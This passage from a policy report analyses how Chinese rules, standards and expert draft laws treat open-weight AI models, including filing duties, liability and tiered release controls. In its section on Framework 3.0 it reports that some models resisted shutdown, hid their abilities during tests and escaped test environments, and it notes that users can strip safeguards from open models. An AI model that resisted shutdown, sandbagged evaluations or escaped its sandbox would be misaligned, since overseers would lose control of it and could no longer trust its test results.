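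Article 11 of these rules could be awkward for companies that build companions on open weights. In a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, the article covers fine-tuning as well as initial training. Providers must use lawful data, protect against data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in a training set) and check the safety of any synthetic data they use for training. The safety assessment must also describe how the provider handled its training data. A company that starts from someone else's weights can usually describe only the data it added. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the new rules in a law journal article for not making clear enough whom they regulate.

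### One model, two companies

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face and to ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models. The developer itself offers no chatbot or paid access. A company in Guangzhou downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on its own data and launches a chatbot for the Chinese public.

| Duty | Developer in Hangzhou | Chatbot company in Guangzhou |
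|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing | None clearly stated | Yes, if the chatbot could influence public opinion (Interim Measures, Art. 17) |
| Training data | None under the Interim Measures while it offers no public service | Lawful data for fine-tuning and a base model from a lawful source (Art. 7) |
| Labels on output | None | Visible and hidden labels (labelling rules, Arts. 4 and 5) |
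| Illegal output | None clearly stated | Legal responsibility as producer (Art. 9); must stop, remove, correct and report (Art. 14) |
| Extra assessment if the chatbot is a companion | None | Yes (human-like interaction rules, Art. 22) |

The Guangzhou company almost certainly needs the full filing. Registration is for apps that call a model already on the CAC's list, and the developer has had no reason to list its model because it offers no public service. Even if the developer had listed it, fine-tuning would have produced a different model from the one the CAC reviewed.

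Older rules on synthetic media might apply to the developer. An April 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun reads them as requiring algorithm filings from "technical supporters" as well as service providers, if they have public-opinion properties. A developer that adapts a model for a client under contract could well be a technical supporter. The case is weaker for a developer that only posts weights on a public site for anyone to download, especially since Article 2 of the rules limits them to using the technology to provide internet information services.

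If the chatbot produces illegal content, regulators will start with the company that runs it. Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes no exception for faults that came with the base model. None of the AI rules discussed here settles whether the company could recover its losses from the developer, or whether an injured user could sue the developer directly. Those questions depend on general civil law and the model's licence. DeepSeek, for example, published its V4 models under the MIT licence, according to Alibaba Cloud's list of open-model licences. The MIT licence supplies the software "as is" and disclaims liability. A company that accepted those terms would struggle to recover its losses, but they would not obviously bind an injured user who never agreed to them.

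These rules give websites that host weights no specific duty to check them. App stores, by contrast, must check labelling materials for generative AI apps and, for companion apps, the safety assessment and filing. Regulators have therefore been willing to make intermediaries responsible for AI products, but neither set of rules mentions model-sharing sites. A hosting site such as ModelScope would have to file if it ran the model as a public chatbot, because it would then be offering a service itself.

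The Interim Measures do not apply to a company abroad that downloads the weights from Hugging Face and serves only customers outside China. If the company offers its service to people in China and breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to ask other agencies to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking access.

### Publication without prior approval

The AI rules in force do not require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, obtain official approval or notify the CAC before publishing the model's weights. Qin Ruibiao (2024) argued that the Interim Measures followed an approach designed for older kinds of AI and had not adapted to an industry in which one large model serves as the base for many separate applications. The labelling rules of 2025 and the human-like interaction rules of 2026 still place most of their duties on whoever runs the service. Enforcement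 has also concentrated on products. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to Merits & Tree's digest.

Officials may still have informal control. Webster, writing in August 2026, has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release "through legal or other means". He concludes that officials did not consider open distribution of recent models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. His conclusion is plausible but assumes that officials had formed a view of these models, and the AI rules included no set step for doing so before the weights were public. A private warning to a developer would also be hard for outsiders to detect.

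How much the gap matters depends on the risk. Political content needs an audience, and in China it reaches one mostly through platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Webster therefore doubts that open-weight models threaten Party rule, and adds that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. Rules on services and platforms are a reasonable response to that risk, but they do much less against cyberattacks, because an attacker with a private copy of a model needs neither an audience nor a Chinese platform. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could eventually persuade Beijing to restrict releases. MOFCOM's proposed export controls on some weights were still a draft when the comment period closed on 15 November.

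## How do standards committees turn expert advice into requirements?

The generative AI measures require a provider to assess the security of its service before filing, but they don't specify a test, sample size or pass mark. The standards committee TC260 set all three. Most of its documents carry no penalties, and a company that departs from one has not necessarily broken any law, but it may struggle to get its chatbot through the filing process.

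TC260 dates from 2002 and works under the Standardization Administration of China, which issues national standards. It also answers to the CAC, and its secretariat is in the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT, so both of the main AI regulators are involved in its work. Members come from ministries, state institutes, universities and companies. In 2016 it let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM take part in drafting.

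### Who writes the drafts

Any organisation can propose a national standard, but in practice TC260 often starts the process by announcing topics and inviting organisations to apply. Once the Standardization Administration accepts a project, a lead organisation gathers a drafting group of institutes, companies and sometimes universities. Under national rules revised in 2022, the public normally has at least 60 days to comment on the draft. The drafters record each comment in a table, along with what they did about it. The committee then votes. At least three-quarters of its members must take part, two-thirds of those voting must approve, and no more than a quarter may vote against. The Standardization Administration publishes the approved text with a number, in which "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard and "GB" a mandatory one.

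These steps leave little public trace of who argued for what, so the lists of drafters are often the best evidence of outside influence. One example is a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications, which TC260's secretariat put out for comment in January 2026. It names 22 organisations, led by the China Electronics Standardization Institute:

- Fourteen are state institutes, centres and laboratories. They include CNCERT (the national cybersecurity response centre), the CAC's data and technology support centre, the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, and the data centres of the education, health and emergency authorities.
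- Two are state-owned banks, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.
- Six are technology companies: Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group, Kuaishou and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business.

The guide also names about 50 individual drafters. Its list of organisations does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Zhipu, three of the best-known publishers of open weights, although the list ends with "and others". They may be absent because the guide covers the use of AI in places such as banks and hospitals, where the user's data systems matter as much as the model.

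A practice guide is quicker to produce than a national standard because TC260's secretariat organises the drafting and publishes the guide itself. In September 2025 TC260 used this format for guidelines on responding to AI security incidents. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines explain how to classify and grade an incident but do not explicitly address frontier risks.

Some proposals start in industry associations. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that associations could bring together security vendors and their customers to write group standards, which an association issues in its own name. He said in the interview, republished in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), that some of these could later become industry or national standards. The government encourages such cooperation. A guide to AI standardisation, translated by CSET,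 a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for closer work on standards along the whole production chain.

Companies know which tests are practical and what they cost, so officials have good reason to consult them. But the companies also help write requirements they will later have to meet. The published lists of drafters cannot show whether a company improved a test or weakened it.

### How one document became part of filing

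*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), the text with the clearest practical effect, began as a supplement to the generative AI measures of July 2023 and turned their general duties into numerical requirements. TC260 circulated a draft in October 2023 and published the final version as a technical document on 29 February 2024.

| What the provider checks | Requirement in the 2024 document |
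|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful |
| Training data, checked by hand | Sample at least 4,000 items; at least 96% must be acceptable |
| Keyword list for filtering | At least 10,000 keywords |
| Answers to test questions | Ask at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000; at least 90% of answers must be acceptable |
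| Questions the model should refuse | Ask at least 300; the model must refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Ask at least 300; the model may refuse no more than 5% |

The question bank must cover 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", and most of the others concern discrimination, unfair commercial conduct and violations of individuals' rights. The limit on refusals prevents a provider from passing by making its chatbot decline every sensitive subject, because the questions that a model should answer include ones on China's political system, history and culture.

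The drafters also covered frontier risks in the document, advising providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to misuse for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. However, they attached no question bank or pass mark to this advice, so a provider could complete every numerical test without measuring any of these abilities.

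Adding weapons questions to the existing test would not have solved the problem. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which makes some sense for offensive or inaccurate text but very little for workable instructions for a biological weapon. The test also examines a service as its provider runs it, while an evaluator of an open-weight model would need to know what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

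TC260 then took the text through the full procedure for a national standard. It published a draft for comment in May 2024. The Standardization Administration issued the standard as GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The national standard covers the same main areas as the 2024 document, namely training data, the model and the provider's security measures. Two companion standards cover training data and its annotation in more detail.

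The standard is still formally voluntary, but the filing process made it necessary in practice. Under the 2024 document, providers had to assess themselves against its requirements when they filed and submit the report. They normally submit their keyword lists and test questions too. A company could try to demonstrate safety another way, but it would have to persuade provincial and national officials to accept its method while its competitors used the familiar one.

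In *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk interview, Sheehan recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. He says those approvals were essentially licences but have since become more like registration. Companies still spend many hours of staff time running tests and submitting the results, and the great majority of that work concerns content. He is describing the whole filing system, so the standard accounts for only part of this work.

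The 2024 document also indirectly affected companies that publish model weights. Under one clause, any provider building on another company's base model was supposed to choose one that had already completed filing. A developer that wanted Chinese companies to use its weights therefore had a commercial reason to file.

A recommended standard on the release of open weights would need a similar connection to an official decision. Developers do not file before they upload weights, so no official would check their paperwork against the standard. Regulators could create the connection by asking for evidence of compliance when a company files a service built on the model, or by asking sites such as ModelScope to require it. Neither route would cover users abroad who download the weights from a foreign site.

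### Three versions of the Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has a broader purpose than GB/T 45654-2025. It lists the risks that its drafters consider important, pairs them with technical and administrative responses, and gives advice to developers and users. TC260 has published a new version each September since 2024, during the CAC's national cybersecurity week.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
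|---|---|---|---|
| Who organised the drafting | TC260 | CNCERT, under CAC guidance | TC260, under CAC guidance |
| Known contributors | Organisations from across the AI field | State technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei | The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, other institutes and companies |
| Open models | Flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it | Flaws spread downstream; criminals can more easily train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |
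| Loss of control | A self-aware AI beyond human control, as an extreme scenario | Humans must keep the final decision | Some models resist shutdown, deceive testers or break out of test environments |
| Examples of countermeasures | General principles and advice for each type of organisation | Closer assessment of inherited flaws; emergency shutdown mechanisms | Safety checks during training; limits on what AI agents may do |

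Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework already covered some frontier risks, as AI Safety in China noted when it came out. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, such as keeping the ability to return to an earlier version and checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 also added a category for AI's wider effects on society, such as job losses, and a five-level risk scale from low to extremely serious.

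Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Its drafters wrote that a defect in an open base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They proposed only to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from base and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call the technical mitigations "unsatisfying", but consider the acknowledgement of misuse a significant development in itself.

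Their criticism is fair. Assessing inherited flaws may help an honest company build a reliable product, but it does nothing to stop a criminal from downloading a sound model and making it dangerous. The drafters offered more for other extreme risks. They advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This could also help with open models, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never acquired, although further training might. For loss of control, they proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, both of which depend on an operator who is willing to use them.

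In an explainer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. Scholars who write such explainers help establish how officials and companies read a new document, although Sheehan and Singer caution that the scholars' readings are an imperfect guide to later regulation.

### Whether version 3.0 does better on open models

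TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The official notice, which 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) carried, names only two participating bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, and both belong to the regulator. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, puts the total at 26 institutes, universities and companies.

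TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes the problem with open models much more precisely than the earlier version. It points out that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can apply a fix to every copy. The same passage criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders have little chance to check them. The drafters evidently did not want to present closed models as the safe alternative.

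The section on loss of control is also more concrete than before. Citing industry reports, the drafters describe models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and others that recognised a test and hid what they could do. They also describe models that broke out of isolated environments and entered real outside systems to get higher test scores. This resembles incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026. The drafters conclude that such behaviour casts doubt on safety evaluations, since a model that behaves differently under test can pass without being safe.

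Sheehan and Singer's complaint was about the remedy, so a better diagnosis does not answer it. The most relevant measure in version 3.0 may be its request that developers validate safety during training, which Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, discusses in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A check at that stage comes before anyone can download the weights, so a bad result could still change what the developer releases. But Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance and gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right of access to training. The developer can therefore run the check alone and publish the weights even if the result is bad.

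Other new measures work better for AI services than for downloadable models. An appendix covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools and limited supervision. As OhmyNews describes the appendix, operators should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. A bank could apply these rules to an agent built on open weights, but an attacker who runs the same model privately has no reason to follow them.

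Some of the necessary tests also seem to be missing. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said soon after the release that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网. This is an unusually direct admission, because his centre helped to draft the framework. The January 2026 practice guide also lists the centre and a Wang Zhiwei among its drafters. If he is the same man, one official both identified a gap and helped to write the document meant to fill it.

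### From framework to standard

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States has done with a comparable document from its own standards agency. Some quick results support their expectation. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for classifying and grading AI risks.

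The standards on labelling AI-generated content are weaker evidence of the framework's influence. The CAC released draft labelling rules only days after version 1.0 of the framework in September 2024, so it must have been working on them already. GB/T 45654-2025 also grew out of a document older than the framework. In both cases, the standard supported a rule that the CAC had made or was preparing, and companies needed the technical details to comply. The agenda for the grading standard came more directly from the framework, so it is a better test of whether the framework can produce requirements by itself.

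The grading system would be awkward to apply to open weights. Version 3.0 still grades risk by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely they use it. A developer can measure capability before it publishes a model, but it can only guess at the other two. The same weights might run a school's homework assistant and a criminal's hacking tool. A regulator that wanted to grade the release itself would have to rely mostly on capability and would need thresholds like those the Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed for dangerous abilities.

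The framework also serves diplomatic purposes. Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be mainly for a domestic audience, partly because it was released at a Chinese event a week before the United Nations meetings where China presented a different AI initiative. Version 3.0 came out shortly before a summit between Xi and Donald Trump. It lists other countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk to AI safety, and OhmyNews reports that an appendix includes a right not to be forced to take sides. Neither point is likely to become a test that developers must pass.

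Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that academic debates on AI governance appeared to have little influence on policy, and that the CAC was using TC260's annual updates to keep its own influence without issuing new binding rules. This may underrate the scholars and engineers in the drafting groups, but it fits the 2024 document. The text included expert concerns about self-copying AI and biological weapons, but its measurable requirements followed the CAC's existing priorities on content.

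New standards may soon cover more of how models are developed. In early November 2026, an NDRC official said China was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers and intended to build security measures into the development process (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Such standards would suit open-weight models better than the current tests of finished services, provided someone checks compliance before the developer uploads the weights.

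## What have legal scholars proposed for open-weight models?

Since 2023, several groups of Chinese legal scholars have written expert draft laws, which are complete bills, with regulators, duties and fines, offered to lawmakers as suggestions. The two best-known come from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law. Neither has legal effect, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes. Both address a developer's responsibilities to others after it releases an open-weight model, which the rules in force barely cover.

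### The two main drafts

Zhou Hui, deputy director of an office for cyber and information law at the academy, leads the group that drafted the Model AI Law, which came out of a government-funded research project. Webster and Zhou, in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, treated version 1.0 as an early sign of how influential policy thinkers approached the subject, but said its link to any eventual law was uncertain. The drafters said in the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* that they kept in constant contact with regulators. The version 3.0 team, which Zhou, Cao and colleagues list in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, includes Hong Yanqing, who later wrote the explainer on TC260's framework.

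The other text, usually called the scholars' draft, is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). A group of six legal academics and an engineer from CAICT wrote it. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, is the member most closely associated with it.

| Draft | Open-source AI in general | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|
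| Model AI Law 1.0 (August 2023) | The state encourages open-source platforms and communities (Art. 16) | No exemption; a developer that breached its duties pays unless it proves it was not at fault (Art. 66) |
| Scholars' draft (March 2024) | The law does not apply to free and open-source AI (Art. 95) | Providers of open-source foundation models do not share liability for illegal use of their models (Art. 90) |
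| Model AI Law 2.0 (April 2024) | Public purchasing, tax incentives and compliance guidelines (Arts. 21, 22 and 59) | Conditional exemption (Art. 71) |
| Model AI Law 3.0 (June 2025) | Adds a definition of open-source AI that includes weights (Art. 90) | Same open-source provisions as 2.0, renumbered |

*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), translated by DigiChina, assumes that a developer keeps control of its model. Article 34 requires developers to suspend or take down a product while a known risk remains unresolved. Article 43 requires developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, to stop serving customers who seriously break the law. A developer can't do either once the weights are on other people's machines. If sued, the developer might argue that nobody could have recalled the copies, but under Article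 66 it would have had to prove that it was not at fault.

Version 2.0 dealt with this by treating parts of a system differently from the whole. Someone who publishes a code module is not liable for damage the module causes, provided they have clearly disclosed what it does and its security risks. The provider of a complete open-source AI must prove that it has a sufficiently strict governance system and has carried out the relevant security measures, and even then its liability may only be reduced. "Sufficiently strict" is open to interpretation, and the obvious place to define it would be the compliance guidelines that Article 59 asks a national AI regulator to write.

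It was still unclear which models counted as open source. Version 3.0 requires developers to release weights and parameters under an open-source licence. Depending on the technology, they must also provide suitable disclosure of training data, a full description of the parameters, or safety and compliance documents. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026), a comparative study in the law journal i-lex, concedes that critics could call this definition vague but defends its flexibility. It says the definition would be the first of open-source AI in any statute. Because disclosing training data is only one of the options, a developer that keeps its data secret could probably still qualify. Most Chinese open-weight models would therefore have a good claim to the exemption.

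The scholars' draft is much more generous to open-source developers. Under Article 90, the provider of a closed foundation model shares liability if it fails to act when it knows, or should know, that a customer is using the model illegally, but open-source providers are exempt. This exemption is reasonable for misuse discovered after release, when the provider can no longer stop it. But Article 95 exempts free and open-source AI from the entire law, with no conditions about testing or documentation.

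Article 95 also undercuts the draft's own safety rules. Article 50 classes foundation models above certain levels of computing power, size and use as "critical AI". Their developers must assess security risks at least once a year and prepare emergency plans. On a plain reading, a developer could avoid these duties by publishing its weights free of charge. The exclusion also seems to make the exception in Article 90 unnecessary, unless the drafters meant that exception for open-source models that are not free. They did not define "open-source" or "free". The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for free and open-source systems, but still requires providers of open general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

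The Model AI Law also keeps a control over open models that the scholars' draft gives up. In version 1.0, a national AI office would maintain a "negative list" of sensitive AI products and services, and anyone would need a permit to develop or provide something on it. The office would normally decide within 45 days and could fine a company up to 4% of the previous year's revenue for proceeding without one. Later versions kept the negative list. According to the drafters, the open-source exemption concerns liability for harm and would not replace a permit. A regulator could therefore use the list to stop a dangerous open release.

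### Who should pay when an open model causes harm?

The case for lighter liability is strongest for volunteers, who earn nothing from fixing a module in an open project and have no contract with the companies that later use it. A small firm that gives away a model is similarly exposed, because one lawsuit could cost more than the firm is worth. If contributors faced that risk, many would stop publishing, and large companies with legal departments would be the most likely to continue. The Model AI Law's drafters argue that openness helps the technology develop, and version 3.0 also includes tax incentives and other support for small and medium-sized firms.

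In a discussion published by Fudan University, Yao Xu argues that because anyone can download a public model and use it as they like, it is hard to connect a later injury to the developer or to say where the developer's responsibility ends. Yao adds that no country makes foundation-model developers bear unlimited joint liability, under which an injured person could claim the whole loss from any one of the parties. Most liability falls on whoever makes the product or application. This is a good argument against unlimited joint liability, but it doesn't justify a full exemption, since a court could still hold a developer responsible for its own carelessness.

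The main objection is that an exemption also protects the party best placed to test the model. The developer has the training data, training records and computing power, and only it can act before the first download. A company that builds a chatbot on the weights may have none of these, yet it would pay for a defect it could not have found. The exemptions would also cover both Alibaba and a student, because they depend on how a model is released, not on who releases it.

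In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi rejects special treatment for open source in principle. He traces the idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits, and argues that giving something away does not exempt the giver from liability for harm. He writes about tort law in general, not China's drafts, but his reasoning applies directly to Article 95 of the scholars' draft.

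Some Chinese lawyers have also opposed an exemption. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on product liability for AI, argues that a separate open-source defence is unnecessary. It proposes adapting the ordinary defences instead, including the one for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product was released. Access to that defence would depend on how risky the AI is, and producers could have a duty to monitor their products after release. A developer of open weights could meet part of this duty by collecting reports of problems, publishing warnings and releasing a corrected version, although it couldn't repair other people's copies.

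The conditional exemption in the Model AI Law is the best reply to the critics. A developer that tests its model and keeps records has evidence to show a court, unlike one that uploads weights without checking them. The separate rule for code modules protects volunteers without giving large companies the same easy terms. Together, these provisions seem a better compromise than excluding open models from the law, provided the governance requirement involves real testing and not just written policies.

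Every version of liability, however, applies only after someone has been hurt, and the damage from a biological weapon could far exceed what any developer can pay. A victim also has to trace the harm to a particular model. ChinaTalk links the exemption in the March 2024 draft to a wider dispute about whether developers should open-source frontier models at all. By 2026, several Chinese scholars were arguing that some models should stay closed.

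### Tiers, and a list of models barred from release

Tiered governance would set the conditions before publication. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, presented a three-tier scheme in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe the tiers as follows:

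- Basic and general-purpose open-source technology would go through a regulatory filing.
- Strategic and frontier open-source technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or would be opened only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

Even the lightest tier could add to the current rules, which do not clearly require a developer that only publishes weights to file. The middle tier would require a decision from officials before release. Because Chen's categories are not defined by measurements, someone would have to decide when a general-purpose model becomes a frontier one, and a developer would need to know the answer before spending heavily on training. The categories also combine a model's danger with its strategic value, so the state could keep a fairly safe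 model closed because rivals would benefit from it.

Huang Li's proposal is more closely tied to what a model can do. In research supported by a major National Social Science Fund project, Huang calls for a negative list of models whose weights developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The Model AI Law's list requires a permit application rather than banning publication.

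The weapons criterion is fairly easy to defend, though it needs a test of how much help is too much. The cyber criterion could cover far more than Huang intends. Read literally, it could ban most strong coding models, including ones that defenders depend on, because a model that helps programmers find and fix vulnerabilities can also help attackers find them. A workable rule would have to set a threshold of ability or measure how much a model adds to the tools attackers already have.

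A senior machine-learning engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a reason to doubt that strict limits are needed yet. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run China's most advanced models at a scale that would threaten national security, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models. Zhipu publishes weights, so this is not a neutral view, but the cost of running large models is a real obstacle. It is less of an obstacle for a small group that needs only a few correct answers, because it could rent machines for a short time.

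Cheung and Wang name Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who helped write the expert draft laws, as advocates of tiered regulation, citing a 2025 article by Zhang and He Jiaxin on responsible innovation in open-source AI. Zhang's group had excluded free and open-source AI from its draft law a year earlier, so her position may have changed. By late July 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiered regulation to the general public.

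Cheung and Wang say that Beijing is "converging" on this approach, but they acknowledge that scholars and official media were still discussing it and that it had not reached legislation. A court roundtable can introduce an idea to judges and officials without committing the ministries that would have to write the rules.

### Open weights as a way to export norms

Zhang Huibin, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, also supports tiers, but he and Xu Lei made an ambitious case for openness in a June 2026 article. They argue that a country that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose access whenever the owner chooses. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems but still leaves users dependent on its owner, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can keep running it. At the court's roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking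 University similarly described open weights as infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but also worried that nobody can recall them.

Zhang and Xu then apply the argument to foreign policy. If China offers strong open-weight models as a "digital public good", they expect other countries to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. They call this "using technology to carry rules" and consider it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. They also see a legal opportunity. In their reading, American law treats weights uploaded to a site such as Hugging Face as published, which makes it hard for Washington to block the spread of Chinese models.

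There is good evidence that Chinese models are spreading. Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. Whether the norms spread with them is less clear. A foreign developer can run Qwen without filing anything with the CAC or following TC260's standards, and can retrain the model to change political answers it dislikes. Shared file formats, software tools and support for Chinese chips are more likely to last, because changing them costs money. The argument also partly conflicts with strict tiers. If China keeps its best models at home, foreign users have more reason to choose someone else's, although China's ordinary models may be enough for many.

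### The national AI law and the scholars' influence

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 work plan, but that September the legislature committed in its plan only to making or revising relevant laws as needed. A government bill still seemed likely when both main groups published their 2024 drafts. That year, members of both groups contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a journal forum whose editors wrote that faster AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, though scholars still disagreed on its aims and structure. Zhou Hui's group published version 3.0 of its draft in June 2025, even though the State Council had dropped the draft law from that year's plan.

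Scholars proposed more AI laws in 2026. Nanjing University scholars published an "AI Basic Law" on 9 April, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes as 13 pages of principles, compared with about 30 pages for each of the two older texts. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector to supply the detail. The draft's high-risk activities include those with capabilities for "cross-border diffusion" that may trigger systemic risk. A regulator could stretch that phrase to cover powerful open-weight models, though Concordia AI mentions no special rule for them. Zhejiang University has also proposed a law, and Concordia AI reported on expert draft AI laws again on 15 October.

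Official signals on a unified AI law have been mixed. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. A month later, the State Council promised to speed up work on one. A short basic law like Nanjing's might meet the objection about rigidity, but it would leave the hard questions about open weights to later rules.

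Some of the scholars' ideas appear in official texts, but this is often weak evidence of influence. The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 promotes an open-source ecosystem, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Both main drafts had done the same, but the Chinese government had funded open-source software long before either was written. The scholars also borrowed from official texts. The Model AI Law's drafters say they took its labelling requirement from the 2023 rules on generative AI.

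The Model AI Law's conditional exemption for open models remains a proposal, as do the permit system and the dedicated regulator. Researchers at Tongji University's law school listed open-source and research exemptions among the features of China's framework, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025). But the freedom to upload weights without a filing comes from the CAC's measures of July 2023, a month before version 1.0 of the Model AI Law appeared, and it does not protect against lawsuits. The CAC's measures contain neither the Model AI Law's exemption nor its definition of open-source AI.

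Tiered governance has come closest to official policy. TC260's framework already grades AI risks, and Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM's draft export controls of October 2026, would use thresholds to control some advanced models. These controls resemble the middle tier that Chen Bing had presented five months earlier. However, by early July MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, so officials may have been working on the same idea independently.

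## What risk thresholds and tests have the research bodies produced?

Chen Bing's tiers and TC260's risk grades require someone to judge how dangerous a model is, but neither provides a way to measure it. Research bodies have tried to provide one. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have defined thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Concordia AI also scores leading models and tracks the results over time. CAICT has tested whether open coding models would help an attacker.

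### The Shanghai framework

The idea of two thresholds comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper named after the principle that a model's safety should improve in step with its capability. A "red line" marks a risk too great to accept, and an earlier "yellow line" marks the point where a model is getting close to it. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while models above it need stricter safeguards and stronger evidence that they are safe.

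In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI built both lines into their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, and published version 2.0 a year later. This Shanghai framework is separate from TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which also has a version 2.0. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts risks into four domains.

| Domain | Source of the danger | What could happen |
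|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious people outside the developer | They use the model to harm individuals, organisations or society |
| Loss of control | A model's tendency to undermine human control | It operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
| Accidents | Operator error or a model's misjudgement | One failure in critical infrastructure sets off others |
| Systemic risks | A mismatch between AI and existing institutions | Widespread use causes harm that no single model would cause alone |

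The laboratory tests models in seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biology and chemistry
- persuasion and manipulation
- scheming, which includes lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly in a test
- AI research and development outside the intended control
- self-replication
- fraud by groups of cooperating models

None of the seven directly measures accidents in infrastructure, so the accident domain has no matching test.

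*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains how a developer should respond to test results. Yellow and red lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. The developer is supposed to keep reducing the risk and retesting until the remaining risk is acceptable.

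### A biological risk, step by step

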